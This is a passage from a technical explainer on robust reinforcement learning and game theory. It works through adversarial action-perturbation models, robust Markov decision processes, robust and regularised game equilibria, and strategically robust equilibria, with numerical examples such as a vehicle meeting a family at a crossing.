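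The values fall or stay the same in every round because the adversary keeps improving, and they never drop below the value of the game. In a discounted problem, each round multiplies the largest remaining gap by at most γ. Tessler and colleagues also analyse a softer version, in which the adversary moves only a fraction η of the way to its new policy and the factor becomes 1 − η + γη. To see why, let v be the old values and Tv the result of putting them into the right-hand side of the equation for V. The new values are at most (1 − η)v + ηTv. The first term keeps a fraction 1 − η of the old gap, and the second keeps at most ηγ.

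With γ = 0.9, full updates bring the gap below 1% of its original size within 44 rounds, while half-size updates may need 90. Tessler and colleagues expect half-size updates to be less sensitive to errors, but leave that analysis to future work. They also show that the adversary's new action is the one the gradient of the value favours. This connects the method to gradient-based training of neural networks, but their convergence proof assumes exact computation, so it doesn't cover such training.

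### Learning from practice

Policy iteration requires knowing the rewards and transition probabilities. Liu and colleagues study an agent that must learn them by practising in a simulator. The problem has S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and each step's reward is between 0 and 1.

Their algorithm keeps an upper and a lower estimate of Q for each action in each state. The agent takes the action with the largest upper estimate, and the adversary takes the one with the smallest lower estimate. At each step of the simulation, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. The algorithm then updates both estimates using the reward and next state. With high probability, the value of the game and the worst-case payoff of the agent's current policy both lie between the upper and lower estimates of the value. The gap between these estimates therefore limits how far the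 current policy's worst-case payoff can be below that of the best policy.

Liu and colleagues prove that, when ε is at most H/S, about SAH³/ε² episodes are enough to find a policy within ε of the best, ignoring logarithmic factors. Over a large number K of episodes, the total shortfall compared with always using the best policy is about √(SAH³K).

Methods for learning general zero-sum games also work here, but Liu and colleagues point out that they need more episodes. The guarantee for one such method is worse by a factor of A, the number of actions, and the guarantee for another is worse by a factor of H², where H is the number of steps. With 10 actions and 20 steps, the guarantees call for 10 and 400 times as many episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner may have to estimate a payoff for every pair of actions in a general game, but one estimate per action is enough in the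 replacement game because each player's action has its own term in the payoff.

The published rates match known lower bounds for ordinary Markov decision processes, where α = 0. Learning to guard against takeovers therefore takes no more data, at this level of precision, than learning the original problem. Liu and colleagues call their algorithm optimal because of this match, but it doesn't rule out faster learning at a particular α above zero. At α = 1, for example, the agent has nothing to learn because its choices have no effect.

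### Shifting every action

In the shift model, the adversary can change the best action even in a single decision. Suppose an agent is filling a container that might overflow, and chooses a number between 0 and 1. The reward equals the action that takes effect if that action is at most 0.9, and is −1 otherwise. Without the adversary, the best choice is 0.9.

With α = 0.2, the action that takes effect is 0.8x + 0.2y. If the agent chooses 0.9, the adversary can raise the action to 0.92, for a reward of −1. To be safe, the agent needs 0.8x + 0.2 to be at most 0.9, so x can be at most 0.875. If the agent chooses 0.875, the adversary does the most harm by choosing 0, which leaves a reward of 0.7. This is the most that a deterministic choice can guarantee. In the original problem, choosing 0.875 earns 0.875, which is 0.025 less than the agent would earn by choosing 0.9.

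More generally, for α up to 0.9 the best deterministic choice is (0.9 − α)/(1 − α). It guarantees a payoff of 0.9 − α, but lowers the payoff in the original problem by 0.1α/(1 − α). Under replacement, 0.9 remains the best choice at every α below 1, because the adversary cannot exploit how close the agent is to the edge.

The agent can guarantee slightly more under shifting by sometimes taking a risk. Suppose it chooses 1 with probability 1/19 and 0.875 otherwise. If the adversary chooses 0, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.7 respectively, for an average of 0.705. To push the occasional 1 over the edge, the adversary must choose more than 0.5, but this also raises the reward from choosing 0.875 above 0.8, so the average is still at least 0.705.

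| Agent's choice | Original problem | Worst case, replacement (α = 0.2) | Worst case, shift (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.9 | **0.9** | **0.52** | −1 |
| Always 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1 with probability 1/19, otherwise 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.421 | **0.705** |

Randomising raises the guarantee by about 0.005. But it lowers the original payoff by about 0.1, because a choice of 1 always overflows when there is no adversary. A user who expects no perturbation most of the time would do better with the deterministic choice.

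(The theorems of Tessler and colleagues assume that rewards change continuously with the action. Replacing the sudden drop at 0.9 with a very steep slope would satisfy this and barely change the numbers.)

Randomising can also matter much more. Tessler and colleagues give an example in which actions range from −1 to 1 and the reward is the square of the action that takes effect. Take α = 0.2 again. If the agent always chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1, and the reward is (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36. If the agent instead chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average reward is

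½(0.8 + 0.2y)² + ½(−0.8 + 0.2y)² = 0.64 + 0.04y²,

which is at least 0.64. The adversary wants to push the action towards zero, but it doesn't know which side the action will be on. For α up to 1/2, the best deterministic choice guarantees (1 − 2α)² and the random one (1 − α)².

Some rewards make randomising unnecessary. If the reward is linear in the action, the reward of an average action equals the average reward, so shifting and replacement give the same payoffs in a single decision. If the reward is concave, the agent can play its average action instead of randomising without lowering its expected reward, whatever the adversary does. Over several steps, these conditions must hold for the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which is harder to check.

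A deterministic policy's worst-case payoff under shifting is again a lower bound on its original payoff, since an adversary who copies the policy leaves every action unchanged. This argument fails for random policies, because two separate draws from the same distribution usually differ. For example, let the reward be minus the square of the action, let α be 1/2, and let the agent choose 1 or −1 with equal probability. The reward is always −1 in the original problem, but the average reward in the shift game is never below −0.5. Always choosing 0 would be better in both problems, but the example shows that a guarantee computed for a random policy in the shift game need not hold without the adversary.

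Shifted actions also make the game harder to solve. According to Tessler and colleagues, policy iteration can still shrink the gap by a factor of γ per round. But the adversary has to solve a one-step game against the agent in each state instead of just finding the lowest value, and the simple gradient step that works for replacement has not been proven to work for shifts.

### Does the adversary see the action first?

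Randomising helps in the squared-reward example only because the adversary moves without seeing the agent's action, as in the earlier example where the adversary had to divide a budget. If the adversary could see the action first, the random policy would guarantee 0.36, the same as the deterministic one.

The same issue arises in robust Markov decision processes, where an adversary chooses the transition probabilities, and sometimes the rewards, from an uncertainty set. The shape of the set determines whether the adversary in effect sees the action. The set is rectangular by state if the adversary's choice in one state never limits its choices in another, as Derman and colleagues assumed for rewards. It is rectangular by state and action if the adversary can also choose separately for each action within a state.

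*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example where this makes a large difference. An agent waits in one state and tries to reach another, which gives a reward of 1 in every step from then on. Action A gets it there with probability p and action B with probability 1 − p, where the adversary chooses p. If the agent fails, it waits and tries again. Arriving by action B adds 1 to the reward, and the discount factor is 1/2.

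If the agent always uses A, the adversary sets p to 0 and the agent waits forever. The same happens if the agent always uses B and the adversary sets p to 1, so neither deterministic policy guarantees more than 0. If the agent uses A with probability x, it gets 4(1 − x)/(2 − x) when p is 0 and 2x/(1 + x) when p is 1. The adversary can't do better by choosing a p between 0 and 1. The two payoffs are equal at x = √3 − 1, or about 0.73, which guarantees the agent 0.845.

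This set is rectangular by state but not by state and action, because a single p governs both actions, and any change in p that hurts one helps the other. If the adversary could choose each action's chance of success separately, it would set both to 0, and no policy, even a random one, would earn anything.

In the general proof for sets that are rectangular by state and action, the adversary minimises separately for each action, so a mixture earns the average of the actions' worst cases, which cannot exceed the highest of them. Grand-Clément describes this as a turn-based game in which the agent picks an action and the adversary then picks the transition probabilities for that action. When the set is rectangular only by state, both players move at the same time, as in matching pennies, and the agent may have to randomise.

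*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a survey with the same main title as Grand-Clément's notes, also finds that the best policy and its value can depend on whether the adversary observes the agent's last action. But randomising isn't always necessary in simultaneous games. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) cites a result by Li and Shapiro that uses saddle points (equilibria of a zero-sum game) to identify when a deterministic policy is optimal for certain robust problems.

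In a robust Markov decision process, the adversary usually fixes the transition probabilities for the whole process, while in a game it can choose them again at every step. Grand-Clément explains that, with discounting, this makes no difference if the set of allowed probabilities is closed and rectangular by state and action, or if it is closed, convex and rectangular only by state. Under these conditions, the adversary has a best strategy that does not depend on the past, so it gains nothing by changing its choice. The agent also has a best policy that depends only on the current state.

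When the set isn't even rectangular by state, the best action in a state can depend on where the process might have started. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent can earn at most 1 − p in one state. In a second state, it can take 0 for certain or a gamble worth 2p − 1 on average. The adversary must choose the same p for both states, and the process ends after one action. An agent that always starts in the second state should refuse the gamble, since the adversary would set p to 0, making it worth −1. But if the agent is equally likely to start in either state, setting p to 0 also raises the payoff in the first state to 1. By gambling half the time in the second state, the agent guarantees an average of 1/4. If it never gambled, the adversary would set p to 1 and the agent's average would be 0.

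Such problems can be NP-hard even when the agent has no choices. In a case Grand-Clément presents, the adversary chooses transition probabilities to try to delay the agent's return to the only state with a reward. Finding the best probabilities for the adversary also determines whether a network contains a loop that passes through every point exactly once.

### The two action models as robust decision processes

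Tessler and colleagues show that the replacement model is itself a robust Markov decision process. For a given adversary policy, let r̄(s) be the average reward for its actions in state s, and let P̄(s′ | s) be the average probability that they lead to s′. The agent then faces a process in which action x has

reward (1 − α) r(s, x) + α r̄(s) and next-state probabilities (1 − α) P(s′ | s, x) + α P̄(s′ | s).

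These processes, taken over all adversary policies, form the uncertainty set. The user only has to choose α, because the original problem determines the rest. However, the set covers only model errors that have the same effect as sometimes taking another available action.

Tessler and colleagues write the possible rewards and the possible transitions as two separate sets, but the equivalence holds only if the same adversary policy generates both. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state worth 10, while another gives a reward of 5 and leads to a state worth 0. Ignoring discounting, an adversary who takes over can limit the agent's total to 5. If it could choose rewards and transitions separately, it could combine the reward of 0 with the state worth 0, for a total of 0.

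The adversary's terms r̄(s) and P̄(s′ | s) are the same for every action of the agent, so the set is rectangular by state but not by state and action. The agent still has no reason to randomise, because the adversary would gain nothing from seeing the intended action first. Even if the adversary could pick a different replacement for each intended action, it would pick the same one for all of them.

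The shift model also gives an uncertainty set that is rectangular by state, since one choice of y changes the outcomes of all the agent's actions together. Here the y that hurts one action may help another, so an adversary who could respond to each action separately would do more damage. In the squared-reward example, such an adversary would lower the guarantee from 0.64 to 0.36.

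## When does a game with uncertain payoffs have the same equilibria as a regularised game?

A game with uncertain payoffs has the same equilibria as a regularised game if every player judges a strategy by its worst-case expected payoff. Each player's regulariser is the most that an adversary could reduce that player's expected payoff by choosing the payoffs. With several players, this reduction can depend on the opponents' strategies as well as the player's own. This dependence can make a zero-sum game much harder to solve, because uncertainty can give the players shared interests.

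### Robust games

Aghassi and Bertsimas introduced this model in *Robust Game Theory* (2006). Each player has an uncertainty set of possible payoff tables, but no probabilities for them. In a robust-optimisation equilibrium, or robust equilibrium for short, each player's strategy maximises their worst-case expected payoff against the others' strategies. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) scales the uncertainty with a single number, from 0 (the original game) to 1 (the maximum uncertainty).

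A robust equilibrium exists if there are finitely many players and actions and the sets of possible payoffs are bounded. With a fixed payoff table, a player's expected payoff is linear in their own strategy. Their worst-case payoff is the lowest of many such linear functions, so it is concave, and any average of two best responses is also a best response. The worst-case payoff also changes continuously with everyone's strategies. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that some strategies are best responses to each other. The usual proof that Nash equilibria exist works the same way, with expected payoffs in place of worst-case payoffs.

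Each player has their own adversary, so two players in the same equilibrium may guard against different payoff tables, although at most one of those tables can be the true one.

### Why the equilibria are the same

Let R be the row player's original table and let E be a table of errors, which the adversary chooses from a set. If the players use strategies p and q, the row player's worst-case payoff is

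min over E of p(R + E)q = pRq − max over E of (−pEq).

The last term, written Ω(p, q), is a support function, as it was for a single decision-maker. It is therefore convex in p for fixed q and can serve as the row player's regulariser.

McMahan, Artiglio and Xie prove in *Roping in Uncertainty* (2024) that a set of strategies is a robust equilibrium if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium of the game with these regularisers. The equation above holds for every p and q, so a player's worst-case payoff in the robust game equals their payoff in the regularised game. The two games therefore have the same best responses and the same equilibria. McMahan and colleagues derive the equation from a duality theorem, but it also follows directly from the fact that pRq doesn't depend on E.

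As a result, any algorithm that solves the regularised game also solves the robust one.

### Which errors match which penalty

The table lists several sets of errors for the row player, who has n actions. Each column of the payoff table corresponds to one of the opponent's actions. Length again means the square root of the sum of squares, and H is entropy.

| Errors the adversary may add | Penalty Ω(p, q) |
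|---|---|
| Up to e in every entry, up or down | e |
| Up to e_ij in the entry for actions i and j | Σ p_i q_j e_ij |
| Errors of total length at most α over the whole table | α × length of p × length of q |
| Errors of length at most α in each column | α × length of p |
| Errors whose sizes add up to at most b in each column | b × largest p_i |
| Errors z_i in each column such that exp(−z_i/τ) averages at most 1 | τ(ln n − H(p)) |

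If every entry may be wrong by up to the same amount, the penalty is constant and the robust equilibria are exactly the original ones. If the maximum error differs between entries, the penalty has the same effect as lowering each entry by its own maximum error. Neither case gives the player a new reason to mix, but limits shared by several entries, like the total budget in the earlier example, do.

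McMahan and colleagues give a formula for other ways of measuring errors across the whole table, but as printed it is correct only for Euclidean norms. In general, each norm in the penalty has to be the dual of the one that limits the errors. For example, if the limit is on the sum of the absolute errors in a column, the penalty uses the largest probability in p.

If the adversary has a separate limit for each column, the penalty does not depend on the opponent's strategy q. The adversary can do the same harm in every column, and q only averages that harm over the columns.

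Any convex regulariser that depends only on the player's own strategy p and has no jumps at the edges of the strategy simplex matches a set of this kind. In this set, the adversary can subtract from each column any vector c for which p·c never exceeds the regulariser at any p. The regulariser is the upper envelope of its tangents, each of the form p·c + k. Since the probabilities in p add up to 1, the constant k can be absorbed by adding it to every entry of c. Every tangent therefore corresponds to a vector the adversary can subtract, so the largest loss the adversary can cause equals the regulariser. The set contains the original payoffs as long as the regulariser is never negative, which is why the entropy penalty in the table includes ln n.

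McMahan and colleagues instead match entropy to a set of payoffs that changes with the player's strategy, as Derman and colleagues did for a single agent. In this set, the payoff of action i rises by at least −τ ln p_i, so the set usually excludes the original payoffs. This kind of robustness is weaker because a player considering a switch in strategy compares worst cases from two different sets.

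The printed version of this set also has a sign reversed, which would make the adversary penalise mixing. In matching pennies, each player would then want to commit to one side of the coin, and no equilibrium would exist because one player would always want to switch. The existence theorem of McMahan and colleagues excludes such cases by requiring the penalty to be convex in the player's own strategy.

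### A worked example

Suppose the row player gets 4 if both players show heads, 3 if both show tails, and 0 otherwise, and the column player pays this amount. If the row player shows heads with probability x and the column player with probability y, the expected payment is

4xy + 3(1 − x)(1 − y).

In the only equilibrium, x and y are both 3/7 and the expected payment is 12/7, or about 1.71.

Now suppose the row player is unsure of the payoffs, with errors of length at most 1 in each column, while the column player is sure of theirs. The regularised payoffs are

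row player: 4xy + 3(1 − x)(1 − y) − √(x² + (1 − x)²)

column player: −4xy − 3(1 − x)(1 − y).

The column player mixes only if heads and tails cost the same, which means 4x = 3(1 − x), so x is still 3/7. For 3/7 to be the row player's best choice, the derivative of their payoff with respect to x must be zero there:

7y − 3 = (2x − 1)/√(x² + (1 − x)²) = −1/5.

This gives y = 2/5. The row player's uncertainty has changed only the column player's strategy. If the column player had kept y at 3/7, the row player would have mixed evenly to limit the adversary's harm, and the column player could have lost less by showing tails more often. With y = 2/5, tails earns the row player 1.8 in the original game and heads earns 1.6, and this difference cancels the row player's incentive to mix more evenly.

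The adversary's worst choice is to subtract 0.6 from both entries for heads and 0.8 from both entries for tails. The row player's payoffs become:

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row shows heads** | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| **Row shows tails** | −0.8 | 2.2 |

With y = 2/5, both rows are worth exactly 1. This is also the original payment of 12/7 minus the penalty of 5/7.

If the players use these strategies in the original game, the row player could gain about 0.09 by always showing tails, and the column player could not gain by changing strategy. The earlier bound for regularisers limits the gain to 0.29, because the penalty ranges from 0.71 for an even mix to 1 for a pure strategy.

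If both players face errors of this size, the equilibrium moves to x ≈ 0.463 and y ≈ 0.414. The worst-case payoffs are about 1.00 for the row player and −2.43 for the column player. They no longer add up to zero because each player expects the errors to go against them.

### When uncertainty makes a zero-sum game hard

In this example, the missing 1.43 doesn't affect what either player should do. Neither player can influence the other's penalty, so we can add each player's penalty to the other's payoff without changing any best response. The row player's payoff becomes pRq − Ω₁(p) + Ω₂(q) and the column player's becomes the negative of that, so the resulting game is zero-sum.

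McMahan and colleagues show that a two-player zero-sum game with uncertain payoffs can be solved in polynomial time if each player's penalty splits into one part for each strategy and these parts are easy to compute and strongly convex (curved by at least a fixed amount everywhere). Entropy and the length of p both qualify. For norm balls, the theorem as printed limits the errors in a way that leaves the opponent's largest probability in the penalty. Limiting the errors in each column separately, as in the example, removes that probability.

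If the penalty doesn't split, the problem can be PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game is one of the hardest problems in this class. Zero-sum games are normally an exception, since linear programming solves them efficiently.

The proof by McMahan and colleagues hides an arbitrary two-player game inside a zero-sum game with uncertain payoffs. Let A and B be the two players' payoff tables, after subtracting a constant so that no entry is positive. In the new game, the row player's payoffs are (A − B)/2 and the column player's are the negative of this. Each entry may be wrong by up to −(A + B)/2 in either direction. The worst-case tables are then

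row player: (A − B)/2 + (A + B)/2 = A

column player: −(A − B)/2 + (A + B)/2 = B.

The robust equilibria of the new game are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria of the old one, so a fast method for finding robust equilibria would also find Nash equilibria.

Applying this to the stag hunt, with 4 subtracted from every payoff, gives a zero-sum game in which the first hunter's payoffs and their possible errors are:

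| | Other plays Stag | Other plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 0 (certain) | −1.5 ± 2.5 |
| **Hare** | 1.5 ± 2.5 | 0 ± 1 |

Without the errors, each player does better with Hare whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to play Hare. With the errors, both playing Stag is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched to Hare would risk losing 1. The players have opposite interests in the payoffs themselves, but both want to avoid uncertain outcomes.

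The problem here is hard even with the simplest kind of uncertainty set, where errors are independent across entries. It is hard because some entries are more uncertain than others. If all the errors had the same maximum size, the penalty would be constant and the game would remain zero-sum.

### Games with many steps

In a Markov game, several players act at the same time in each state, and their joint action determines the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. McMahan and colleagues extend the equivalence to Markov games with a fixed number of steps. If only the rewards are uncertain, player i's worst-case value in state s is

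V_i(s) = expected reward + expected V_i(s′) − Ω_i(s),

where s′ is the next state and Ω_i(s) is the penalty for the strategies the players use in s. To find an equilibrium, we start from the last step, where each state is a one-step game with uncertain payoffs. We solve the regularised version of each, add the resulting values to the rewards one step earlier, and repeat.

The uncertainty set must be rectangular by state and by step, because the proof combines the worst choice at each state and step into a single choice for the whole game, which must also be in the set.

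Suppose instead that a player can take a guaranteed 8.5 or play on for two steps with a reward of 5 in each, and that the adversary can cut the two rewards by a total of 1. Playing on is worth at least 9. Subtracting 1 at each step would give 8, so taking the 8.5 would wrongly appear better. Each state has the same set of payoff tables as it would if the adversary could cut 1 at every step, so any penalty computed separately for each state is the same in both cases.

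If the transition probabilities are uncertain, the penalty also depends on how much the player values the next states, as it did for a single agent. Suppose a joint action leads to state G with probability 0.7 and to state B otherwise, and the adversary can shift up to 0.1 of the probability between them. A player who values G at 10 and B at 0 expects 7, or 6 in the worst case. A player with the opposite values expects 3, or 2 in the worst case. The first player guards against G becoming less likely, and the second guards against it becoming more likely. McMahan and colleagues prove that the equivalence still holds if the regulariser can depend on these values.

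They also derive a simple penalty for transition probabilities in a norm ball, proportional to the norm of the vector of next-state values. However, the ball includes vectors that are not probability distributions, because their entries needn't add up to 1, so the penalty can exceed the harm that any valid change in the transitions could cause. For example, if every next state is worth 10, changing the transition probabilities can't hurt any player, but the penalty is still positive.

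McMahan and colleagues show that zero-sum games with uncertain transitions are PPAD-hard to solve, even with two states and two steps. They prove this by using the transitions to reproduce the hard one-step games.

For uncertain rewards, they claim that zero-sum Markov games remain easy to solve if the penalties split in every state. Their proof needs a further condition, because it treats the two players' later values as exact opposites, and in the coin example these were 1.00 and −2.43. The difference is harmless in a one-step game, but over several steps the players' actions can determine how much both could lose later.

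The problem appears if the errors in the zero-sum stag hunt are delayed by one step. The first-step rewards are then certain, and each pair of actions leads to its own state, where the only reward is 0 plus the possible error from that entry of the table. The penalty in each of these states is constant, so it splits trivially, but the players' first decision is again a stag hunt. Adding small convex penalties to meet the published definition would not remove the second equilibrium. The same delay works for any two-player game, so penalties that split do not make the problem easy in general. The efficient method works if the two players' worst-case values have the same sum in every state they might reach next.

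### Do robust equilibria exist in games without an end?

A Markov game in which each player guards against a set of transition probabilities is also called a distributionally robust Markov game. In *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, Roch and Wang (2026) review when equilibria are known to exist in these games. For games with a fixed number of steps, earlier researchers proved existence by working backwards from the last step. For discounted games, the proof by Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall relies on the equation for a player's worst-case values having only one solution.

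Neither argument works when players care about their average reward over an endless game. Roch and Wang construct a zero-sum game with three states and two actions that has no robust equilibrium in stationary strategies, which depend only on the current state. The arguments fail because long-run averages can jump. If a player leaves a bad state forever with probability x in each step, the time spent there doesn't affect the average for any x above zero. At x = 0, the player never leaves, so the average jumps. Kakutani's theorem requires best responses to vary without such jumps. In Roch and Wang's game, the adversary causes jumps by redirecting play into a different group of states when a player's strategy changes slightly.

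Roch and Wang prove that a stationary equilibrium exists if the game is irreducible, meaning every state can be reached from every other whatever the players do and whichever allowed transitions the adversary picks. They also prove existence under a weaker condition that allows several groups of states between which play may not move. Robust equilibria of discounted games approximate the average-reward equilibrium as the discount factor approaches 1.

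The classical theory of zero-sum games is little help here because the row player's adversary and the column player's adversary generally choose different transitions. The most the row player can guarantee therefore need not equal the least the column player can hold them to, so even a discounted zero-sum game has to be treated as one in which the players' interests partly coincide. One proposed algorithm repeatedly solves an ordinary game in each state, and solving such a game is PPAD-hard in general.

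### Learning a robust equilibrium from samples

Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoids this difficulty by seeking a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action and recommends to each player their part of it, and no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. In the robust version, no player can raise their worst-case payoff by doing so. Simple learning rules find coarse correlated equilibria in ordinary games, while a Nash equilibrium can be too hard to compute.

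Wang's learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and joint action. The true transition probabilities may differ from the simulator's, with up to ρ of the probability moved to other next states, separately for each state and joint action. An earlier method by Shi and colleagues estimates the transitions for every joint action, so the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of players. For example, ten players with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions.

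In ordinary games, each player can avoid this by averaging over what the others do. In a robust game, averaging first gives the wrong answer. Wang's example has two next states, worth 0 and 1, and an adversary that can move half of the probability. The opponents are equally likely to choose an action that leads to the first state or one that leads to the second. The worst cases for these actions are 0 and 1/2, which average 1/4. But if a player averages the transitions first, each state has probability 1/2, and the adversary can move all the probability to the state worth 0, so the worst case is 0.

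Wang's algorithm therefore draws a batch of samples for one joint action at a time and computes the worst case from the frequencies in the batch. With n samples, the average error is at most D/(2√n), where D is the difference between the best and worst next-state values, regardless of the number of states. All the players use the same batch to update their own strategies. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, as in the planning method above.

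For a game with S states, H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the two methods need about

Wang: S A H⁵ D⁴/ε⁴ samples

Shi and colleagues: S J H³ D/ε² samples

to come within ε of an equilibrium, ignoring constants and logarithms. A is the largest number of actions any player has, J is the number of joint actions, and D is the smaller of H and 1/ρ. More uncertainty thus lowers both bounds. An adversary that can send play to the worst state with probability ρ in each step soon wipes out the advantage of starting in a good one, so the learner has smaller differences in value to estimate.

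Which bound is smaller depends on the game. With 10 steps, ρ = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, Wang's bound is about 24 times smaller for the ten players above. For three players with five actions each, it is 3,200 times larger. Shi and colleagues' method can also learn robust Nash equilibria, but its bound is on the number of samples, not the computing time needed to find an equilibrium.

Players without such a simulator have to reach informative states by playing. Wang reports that the known guarantees for this case either grow with the number of joint actions or require further conditions, such as a tight limit on how much the transitions can differ.

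## What happens when players guard against opponents who stray from equilibrium?

Players who guard against straying opponents avoid strategies that do well only if everyone behaves as expected. A little caution may change nothing, while a lot leads every player to a security strategy. With moderate caution, the players can settle on outcomes that are neither Nash equilibria nor pairs of security strategies. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025) call these outcomes strategically robust equilibria in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*. They report that caution often raises every player's payoff, but the effect depends heavily on which equilibrium the players start from.

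In a robust game, each player guards against a fixed set of payoff tables. Here the payoffs are certain, and each player guards against an ambiguity set centred on the strategies the others use in equilibrium. If the equilibrium moves, the ambiguity set moves with it. Write B(q) for the set around the opponents' strategies q, and U(p, σ) for a player's expected payoff from playing p against σ. In a strategically robust equilibrium, every player's strategy p maximises

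min over σ in B(q) of U(p, σ).

The perturbation strength is the radius ε of the set. When ε is zero, the set contains only q, and the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium. When ε is large enough for the set to contain everything the opponents could do, each player uses a security strategy.

(*Robust equilibria in continuous games* (2025) uses the term "strategically robust" differently, for an equilibrium that remains an equilibrium in every game close enough to the original.)

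### Measuring how far an opponent strays

Lanzetti and colleagues measure distance by optimal transport. The analyst first chooses a distance d(a, b) between every two actions. Moving an amount m of probability from a to b then costs m times d(a, b), and the distance between two strategies is the lowest total cost of turning one into the other. (A more general version raises the distances to a power.)

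With two actions at distance 1, this is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move. If an opponent's equilibrium strategy takes the first action with probability 0.7, a radius of 0.1 covers probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8, and if the equilibrium probability is 1, it covers 0.9 to 1. With three or more actions, the analyst can treat some mistakes as larger than others. For example, a driver who means to stop may be more likely to slow down than to continue at full speed, so the analyst could put stopping closer to slowing down.

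When a player has several opponents, the set contains probability distributions over their joint actions, so it covers opponents who stray together as well as those who stray independently.

Lanzetti and colleagues reject sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence because they don't protect against actions the opponent never uses in equilibrium. The divergence of σ from q is Σ σ_i ln(σ_i/q_i), which is infinite if σ uses an action that q does not. In the stag hunt, such a set around the strategy of always hunting stag contains no other strategy, however large its radius. Swapping σ and q solves this problem, since a partner who strays with probability t then has a divergence of −ln(1 − t). But no finite radius then covers a partner who always strays, whereas a total variation radius of 1 covers every strategy.

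### A vehicle and a family at a crossing

In the main example of Lanzetti and colleagues, an autonomous vehicle approaches a father and daughter who want to cross the road. Dörfler (2026), a co-author, gives the payoffs in slides with the same title as the paper. The vehicle's payoff comes first:

| | Family waits | Family crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **Maintain speed** | 10, −1 | −50, −100 |
| **Decelerate** | 9, −1 | −5, −10 |
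| **Stop** | 0, −1 | 0, 10 |

The game has two pure Nash equilibria. In one, the vehicle maintains its speed and the family waits, and in the other, the vehicle stops and the family crosses. In a third, mixed equilibrium, the vehicle decelerates with probability 0.55 and otherwise stops, while the family crosses with probability 9/14.

The security strategies are for the vehicle to stop and the family to wait. They keep each player safe whatever the other does, but if both use them, neither proceeds. Lanzetti and colleagues argue that the natural outcome is for the vehicle to decelerate and the family to wait. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because a vehicle that is certain the family will wait gains 1 by maintaining its speed.

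Now suppose both sides guard against deviations of up to ε in total variation. If the family's equilibrium strategy is to wait, the vehicle's worst case is that the family crosses with probability ε. The vehicle's actions are then worth

maintain: 10 − 60ε

decelerate: 9 − 14ε

stop: 0.

Maintaining speed is best up to ε = 1/46, or about 0.022. Decelerating is best from there to 9/14, or about 0.643, and stopping is best beyond that. The family should wait in all three cases.

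If the vehicle's equilibrium strategy is to stop, the family's worst case is that the vehicle drives through at full speed with probability ε. Crossing is then worth 10 − 110ε and waiting is worth −1, so the family crosses only if ε is at most 0.1. The mixed equilibrium also disappears at 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.643, the only equilibrium is for the vehicle to decelerate and the family to wait.

Lanzetti and colleagues report slightly different thresholds of 0.03, 0.11 and 0.65, presumably because they solved the game numerically at spaced values of ε.

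The vehicle gives up little by decelerating. If 3% of families cross when they should wait, it earns 8.58 on average by decelerating and 8.2 by maintaining speed. Decelerating also makes its payoff vary much less, with a standard deviation of 2.4 instead of 10.2. If 10% cross, it averages 7.6 by decelerating and 4 by maintaining speed.

If only the vehicle guards against deviations, the equilibrium in which it stops and the family crosses survives at every radius. The choice of distance can also change the result. If the distance between stopping and maintaining speed is 2 and the other distances remain 1, the same radius allows half as much probability to move between those two actions, so the family keeps crossing in front of a stopping vehicle up to a radius of 0.2.

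In the original game, a player can gain at most εD by leaving a strategically robust equilibrium, where D is the most that a change in the opponents' actions can alter the player's payoff. This follows from the earlier bound for regularisers because, when distance is measured by total variation, caution lowers a strategy's payoff by between 0 and εD. For the vehicle, D is 60, so at ε = 0.1 the bound is 6. The vehicle would actually gain 1 by maintaining speed.

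### An adversary who pays for distance

Finding a best response seems to require a search over infinitely many strategies in the ambiguity set. Lanzetti and colleagues avoid this by letting an imaginary adversary change the opponents' actions one at a time, at a price λ per unit of distance. The player's worst-case payoff equals

max over λ ≥ 0 of { E[ min over b of (U(p, b) + λ d(a, b)) ] − λε },

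where a is the opponents' original action, drawn from q, and b is the action the adversary puts in its place. The adversary pays the player λ d(a, b) for the change, and the player pays a fixed fee of λε.

For any price, the expression in braces is a lower bound on the player's worst-case payoff. Turning q into any strategy σ in the ambiguity set costs at most ε on average, so the adversary pays at most λε, and the fee at least offsets this payment. The adversary could also choose replacements that do more harm than σ does, so the expression is never above U(p, σ). By the duality theorem of linear programming, the two sides are equal at the best price.

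Suppose the vehicle decelerates when the family is expected to wait. The adversary can leave the vehicle with 9, or make the family cross, which leaves it with −5 + λ. At a price of λ = 14, both options give 9, so the vehicle's worst-case payoff after the fee is 9 − 14ε. At a lower price, the adversary would make the family cross and the vehicle would get less. At a higher price, the fee would be larger, but the vehicle's worst-case payoff before the fee would still be 9.

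The formula turns the problem into an ordinary game, which Lanzetti and colleagues call a surrogate game. Each player chooses a strategy and a price, and receives the payoff in braces. A player's price doesn't affect anyone else's payoff, so in a Nash equilibrium of the surrogate game, every player picks the price that makes the formula exact and the strategy with the best worst case. These strategies form a strategically robust equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, any strategically robust equilibrium of the original game, together with the prices that make the formula exact, is a Nash equilibrium of the surrogate game.

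### Existence and computation

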